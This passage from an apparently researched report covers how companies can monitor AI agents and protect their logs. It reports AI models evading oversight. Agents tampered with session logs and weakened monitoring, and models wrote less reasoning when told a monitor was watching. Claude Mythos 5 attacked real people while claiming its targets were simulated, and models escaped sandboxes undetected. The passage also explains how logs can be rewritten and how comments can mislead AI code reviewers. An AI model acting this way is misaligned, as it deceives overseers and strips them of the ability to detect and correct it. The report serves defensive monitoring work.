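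These results don't necessarily conflict. The first study measured how well monitors performed, while the other two measured how well a model can control its reasoning, which OpenAI calls an imperfect proxy for monitorability. The effect may also depend on the model and the kind of training, so a company shouldn't assume that a result for one model applies to its successor.

Training may also be able to repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They use a quantity called mutual information:

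I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

C is the reasoning, Y is the output and H is uncertainty. The first term is a reader's uncertainty about the output without the reasoning, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after reading it. The reward is therefore high when a reader can learn a lot from the reasoning about what the model will do. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one.

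The researchers tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, through compression, training against a monitor, or training on artificial documents. The reasoning became easier to monitor in all three. In models without this problem, the method made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning, although reasoning can predict an action without revealing the motive.

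### Models that need to write less

A model can also become harder to monitor because it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's November study linked this ability to better pretraining and to some changes in the model's architecture. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues that the link with pretraining is consistent across the available evidence. Developers try to reduce perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and each reduction tends to let the model do more reasoning unwritten. If that is right, written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as a side effect of ordinary progress, even if no developer penalises a model's thoughts.

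OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model that solved 40-minute maths problems without written working in AISI's tests, illustrates the trend. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports that the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 joint paper, which asked developers to report such changes. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors.

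Reasoning text still has some use. 凤凰网科技 also reports that OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to tamper with their own records or weaken the monitoring of internal work, and that their reasoning remained transparent in those cases. But OpenAI can report only the cases it knows about, and it is less likely to know about any agents that did the same without writing about it.

AISI's researchers expected some of this decline. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) used 25 expert interviews, a literature review and internal analysis to assess how oversight was likely to change. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that support monitoring were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

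*Astra is hard to monitor* goes further and predicts that within a year, reasoning text will very probably be inadequate for OpenAI's current uses of it. The post also says that OpenAI has no promising replacement, though the company is investing in other methods. Bakker and Anwar's results give some reason to think that developers could slow the decline, but AISI sees no sign that it will reverse by itself.

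### Agents that know about the monitor

Tests of a monitor rely on agents behaving the same way in the test as they do at work. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. A model that suspects it is being tested may misbehave less or write more carefully, and either would distort the measured catch rate.

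OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning text when told that a monitor was watching, according to 凤凰网科技. A company that mentions monitoring in its agents' instructions should check whether its own agents do the same and whether its monitor's catch rate also falls. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, but only when researchers explicitly told them to, and it has no figures on how often they do this in ordinary use.

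An agent can also write a full explanation that misleads the monitor. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a July incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI hacking test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

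A monitor that believed this reasoning could conclude that the agent had made an honest mistake, or that the attack was harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat the behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model writes that the situation is simulated. A company could adopt a similar rule and let an agent's reasoning raise its suspicion score but never excuse an action outside its permissions.

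### Choosing which signals to combine

A team that has raw reasoning text should generally monitor both the reasoning and the actions. In the tests by OpenAI and METR, reasoning often revealed problems that the actions did not, while actions remain visible when an agent writes little or gives a false excuse. The team could use two monitors and raise an alert when either finds a problem. Their false alerts would add up, so to stay within 100 a day, the team could allow each monitor 50. It should then check that the pair catches more than a single monitor allowed all 100.

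Requiring both monitors to agree would reduce alerts but miss the cases that only one of them can detect. The team might accept those misses for a read-only task, but if the agent can delete production data, it would be safer to let either monitor hold the command.

Many companies can get only summaries of their agents' reasoning. They can test whether these help by repeating METR's experiment on a small scale, planting misbehaviour in their own tasks and comparing the catch rate with and without the summaries at the same false-alarm rate. If the catch rate barely changes, the summaries are not worth much as a monitoring signal, though reviewers may still find them convenient.

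When no reasoning is available, the team has to monitor actions alone, and AISI's December results suggest that this can miss successful escapes. AISI had models try to get out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor read only their actions. In the sandbox with the weakest protection, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The figure was 32% for the newest model AISI tested, which it calls DERWENT without naming the developer.

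The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the rate for the released model may be lower. The measure also combines escaping with avoiding an alert, so part of the increase may have come from models escaping more often.

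The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions. AISI similarly considers monitoring most useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. Strict permissions block some harmful actions outright and force an agent to take more steps to carry out the others, which gives the monitor more to detect. A team without reasoning text should also use the most capable monitor it can afford and require a person's approval for actions that it can't reverse.

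The company could also use a different agent for the riskiest work, but it would need a model whose raw reasoning it can read, such as one of DeepSeek's. OpenAI found in 2025 that a smaller model that reasons at length can perform nearly as well as a larger model that reasons briefly, and be easier to monitor. It called the extra computation, or the slight loss of capability, a "monitorability tax". The results came from mathematics, science and coding tasks, and OpenAI trained each model only once, so a team should test the trade-off on its own tasks first.

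Asking the agent follow-up questions may also help. OpenAI asked models whether they had done anything "sketchy" and let the monitor read the reasoning the models produced before replying. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short, but the replies alone helped less. A customer who sees only the replies should therefore not treat a "no" as clearing the agent.

### When the monitor finds nothing

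How reassuring a clean result is depends on how often the monitor would have caught a bad session. If c is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate, a session without an alert has its odds of being bad multiplied by:

(1 − c) / (1 − f)

With METR's results for GPT-5, the multiplier is 0.48 / 0.95, or about a half, when the monitor can't read the reasoning, and 0.20 / 0.95, or about a fifth, when it can. Out of 100 bad sessions like those in the experiment, the monitor would miss 48 without the reasoning and 20 with it.

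The improvement depends on agents continuing to write about what they are doing. If a newer agent solves the same task without writing out its reasoning, the catch rate may fall back towards 52%. The narration would also look cleaner and trigger fewer alerts, which a manager could mistake for better behaviour. A company can tell the difference only by repeating the test with planted misbehaviour each time it changes the agent, the monitor or the form in which it receives the reasoning.

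The catch rate also varies with the type of misbehaviour. A monitor that catches nearly every long, complicated break-in may miss an agent that alters one number in a file. A useful monitoring report would therefore give the result and the catch rate for each type, for example "no alerts for altered records; this monitor caught 30% of them in our tests", so that readers know to check the records directly.

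## Protecting the record from editing and planted text

Checking records directly works only if nobody has changed them. The agent that writes the narration may be mistaken or hostile. Storing the narration also carries risks, because someone may edit the record, write it to mislead the defender's own AI tools, or steal it for the secrets it contains.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

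In the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied were interested in tampering with their own session logs. About 7% of the logs contained small falsified entries, but the researchers saw no agent succeed in changing earlier entries.

The basic defence is to have other software record the agent's actions and store the log where the agent has no permission to write. Vispute and Kadam propose logging of this kind, with the log folder shared with the host machine for later analysis. An agent that breaks out of its container might reach the folder, so it is safer to send each entry to another machine immediately. The logging software also misses any action that doesn't pass through the points it monitors.

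Append-only storage allows new entries but prevents the editing or deletion of old ones. It can't stop an agent from adding false entries, and an administrator may be able to switch the restriction off. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that when an organisation runs such a log itself, outsiders still have to trust that organisation.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the hash, and it is practically impossible to find different data with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the hash of the entry before it. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' actions, computes the hash of entry n as:

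hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the content of the entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The following log is invented, with hashes shortened from 64 characters to four.

| n | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened customers.csv | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Deleted customers.csv | 7c1e | b40d |
| 3 | Sent report to manager | b40d | 52fa |

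Suppose someone changes "Deleted" to "Opened" in entry 2. An investigator who recomputes that entry's hash will get e93a, which doesn't match the stored b40d. If the editor also replaces b40d with e93a in entry 2, the new hash won't match the copy of b40d stored in entry 3.

An editor who can rewrite the whole log can fix that too by recomputing entry 3, which changes its hash to 19c8. The chain is consistent again, and only someone with a separate copy of the original final hash, 52fa, can detect the change. The same is true if the editor removes entry 3, because the first two entries still form a consistent chain. A company should therefore regularly copy the latest hash to a place that the log's administrators can't alter. A copy made at noon can reveal changes only to entries written by then.

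A hash chain also can't detect an entry that was false when it was written or an action that was never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system of this kind, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

### Comparing the log with a second record

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this limitation by making Aider, a coding harness, falsify its own record as it ran. In 14 runs Aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The harness's hash chain verified all 28 records, but a separate record kept outside the harness exposed every falsification.

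This is a problem for ordinary action logs, because the harness usually writes them. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software running the agent. Logs can also lose entries without tampering. When the researchers ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, with GPT-5.5, the saved records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. SWE-agent had rejected some of the model's replies without recording the replies or the rejections.

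Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. In one study, researchers made one change to each of 115 records and asked people and models to find the altered ones.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Original records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |

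The second record worked much better. It contained every message between the harness and the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. Software compared it with the harness's record to find anything omitted, invented or changed, much as Vispute and Kadam's reconciler would. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations. It found no invented or changed text in 84 unaltered records, though it did report the tool calls that SWE-agent itself had dropped.

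The method can miss a false tool result if the harness both gives it to the model and writes it in the log, because the message records then agree with the log. The researchers tested this by changing failed software tests to passes, and the record of running programs revealed all 11 cases because it held the tests' exit codes. The final tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so it can only be checked against an exit code. The company running the agent could also rewrite the second record, but that record can be checked against the model provider's copies. In this experiment, the two matched for all 708 calls. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the results may not apply to runs lasting days.

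Even a perfect match shows only that the agent wrote certain words, not that they were true. Network and operating-system records can help check whether they were. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a hypothetical firm has a signed, hash-chained log that verifies correctly and lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao leaves the question undecided until another record shows who sent the email. Giving each agent its own account would remove the last explanation.

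The gateway can't detect a message sent by another route. Network records may show when data left and how much, but often not the contents of encrypted traffic. Operating-system records cover only the machines that produce them. The entries also need enough detail for matching. Zhao notes that the minimum fields in one draft internet standard include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient.

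Disproving a claim about an agent takes much less evidence than supporting it. Suppose a firm claims that a person approves every external email. One external email that was confirmed as sent but has no approval in a complete approval log disproves the claim. To support it, the firm needs an independent log that no external email can bypass, and an approval for each email in that log. Zhao doesn't count a confirmation logged by the agent's own interface as an approval, because the agent's side wrote it.

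### Comments aimed at the defender's AI tools

Security teams also use models to judge whether code is malicious, and some attackers now write comments for those models. In March 2026, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found scripts on its platform with comments written to convince AI reviewers that the code was harmless. The following month, Cloudflare (2026) reported how well such comments work.

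Researchers added varying numbers of reassuring comments to 100 scripts that they had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, then had seven models classify the scripts in a total of 18,400 calls. With no added comments, the models detected 67% of the scripts on average. A moderate number of comments reduced one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%, but the three most capable models detected as many scripts as before or slightly more. With a very large number of comments, five of the seven models detected more scripts than they had without any.

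The test included no harmless scripts, so a model that called everything malicious would have scored 100%, which makes the higher detection rates less reassuring. Some legitimate developers also write notes for AI tools, and Cloudflare warns against mistaking their work for malicious code because of overzealous documentation. The researchers inserted their comments automatically and acknowledge that real attackers might be subtler. They don't name the models, so a security team would have to test its own.

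Cloudflare recommends removing comments before a model reads the code. This is easy to automate, but it also removes evidence, and would have deleted the JADEPUFFER agent's remark about which databases were worth destroying. Removing comments also leaves text in variable names and printed messages. Cloudflare suggests replacing the variable names with neutral ones.

A team can keep the evidence by having the model judge the code twice, in separate sessions, once without comments and once with them.

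| Verdict without comments | Verdict with comments | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | Handle as a normal detection |
| Malicious | Harmless | Keep the malicious verdict and have a person check whether the comments were meant to mislead |
| Harmless | Malicious | Check whether the behaviour fits the purpose given in the comments |
| Harmless | Harmless | Rely on behavioural monitoring, since the model may have missed the attack both times |

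A model may also change its verdict by chance, so the team should repeat the comparison before concluding much from a difference. Removing comments won't help much with attacks that the model would miss even without them. Cloudflare found that other properties of a script affected detection far more than comments did.

The model's instructions should state that everything in the script is material to assess, including any text that looks like an instruction. This helps but doesn't guarantee protection, because the model reads its instructions and the script together. A model that reads hostile code should therefore not be able to close alerts, change security rules or run commands. Some models in Cloudflare's test returned garbled replies or refused to answer, so the surrounding software should leave a case open when it gets no usable verdict.

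Cloudflare also advises against using a language model as the sole auditor. A second model from another developer may help, because the comments affected the seven models differently, but both could miss the same attack. Before a company releases a quarantined program or tells customers that their data is safe, it should have a person's approval and evidence of what the code did.

The same precautions apply when a model reads an attacker's session logs. These logs can influence the model even when nobody wrote them to persuade it, as happened in the Hugging Face investigation.

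### Secrets in session logs

A log detailed enough for an investigation is also useful to an attacker. Session logs can contain source code, internal web addresses, deployment procedures, sensitive business information and passwords used in commands. If an agent has been debugging a customer database, its log may include personal data from tool output. In August 2026 SpecterOps released Blacklight, a toolkit for finding the files that Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity command-line agent leave on computers.

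Even a log that contains no passwords can show which projects a person works on and which systems they can reach. It also brings together information otherwise spread across several applications. SpecterOps says this data is easier to read than browser data or most credentials stored on a computer. Attackers already take such files, and in the OALABS case they stole a developer's whole Claude installation.

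SpecterOps advises companies to find out where these files are, restrict and monitor access to them, and set retention policies. A company can list the files using only their names, owners, permissions and sizes, without opening anyone's conversations. Monitoring is harder because standard tools often record changes to a file but not reads. On Windows, for example, an administrator has to turn on auditing for the relevant folders, or a thief could copy every session log without leaving a record of having read it.

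OpenAI and Anthropic also offer business customers feeds of account and usage events. These give a security team some evidence that an intruder on the affected computer can't edit, because it comes from outside that computer.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require organisations to keep logs for systems it classes as high-risk. The classification depends on how an agent is used, so the requirement probably covers an agent that screens job applicants but not one that fixes a company's own code.

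Under *Article 12* of the Act, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, or to monitoring it after it goes on sale and while it is in use. The article specifies which data to record only for remote biometric identification, where the records must include the times of use and the people who verified the results.

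Article 12 doesn't mention reasoning text, plans or explanations. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A tool call fairly clearly counts as an event. A regulator might argue that an agent's stated plan is also relevant to identifying a risk, but the Article doesn't make clear whether a company has to keep the plan. It also doesn't require hash chains or a second record.

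Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, requires companies that develop high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for organisations that use these systems.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set two new dates:

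- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I

Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Technical standards may eventually clarify what to log. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) describes an international standard and a European one that both serve Article 12. Neither was final in June, and Zhao reports that both were still unfinished in September.

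### Keeping logs or deleting them

Deleting logs quickly limits what a thief can take, but it can also destroy evidence that investigators need. If a company deletes session logs after 30 days and discovers an intrusion 60 days after it began, it has lost the agent's account of how the attack started. Keeping all logs for years would preserve that account, but it would also preserve every password and customer record in them.

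The company can reduce the conflict by keeping the less sensitive parts of the record longer. Times, tool names and results are usually less sensitive than prompts, narration and full tool output. It could also replace each password with a label before storing the log. If the same password always gets the same label, an investigator can still see where the agent used it. Once the company suspects an incident, it should pause deletion for the affected systems.

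A hash chain can still allow deletion. *aiAuthZ* describes a system in which the chain covers the decision to allow or refuse each action and a hash of the content, while the encrypted content is stored separately. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content and adds a record of the erasure to the chain, which still verifies. However, someone might recover short content, such as a phone number, from its hash by hashing every possibility until one matches.

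After the erasure, an investigator can still tell that the agent requested an action and whether the system allowed it. The agent's explanation is gone unless another copy survives. If one does, the investigator can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the chain to check whether anyone has changed it.
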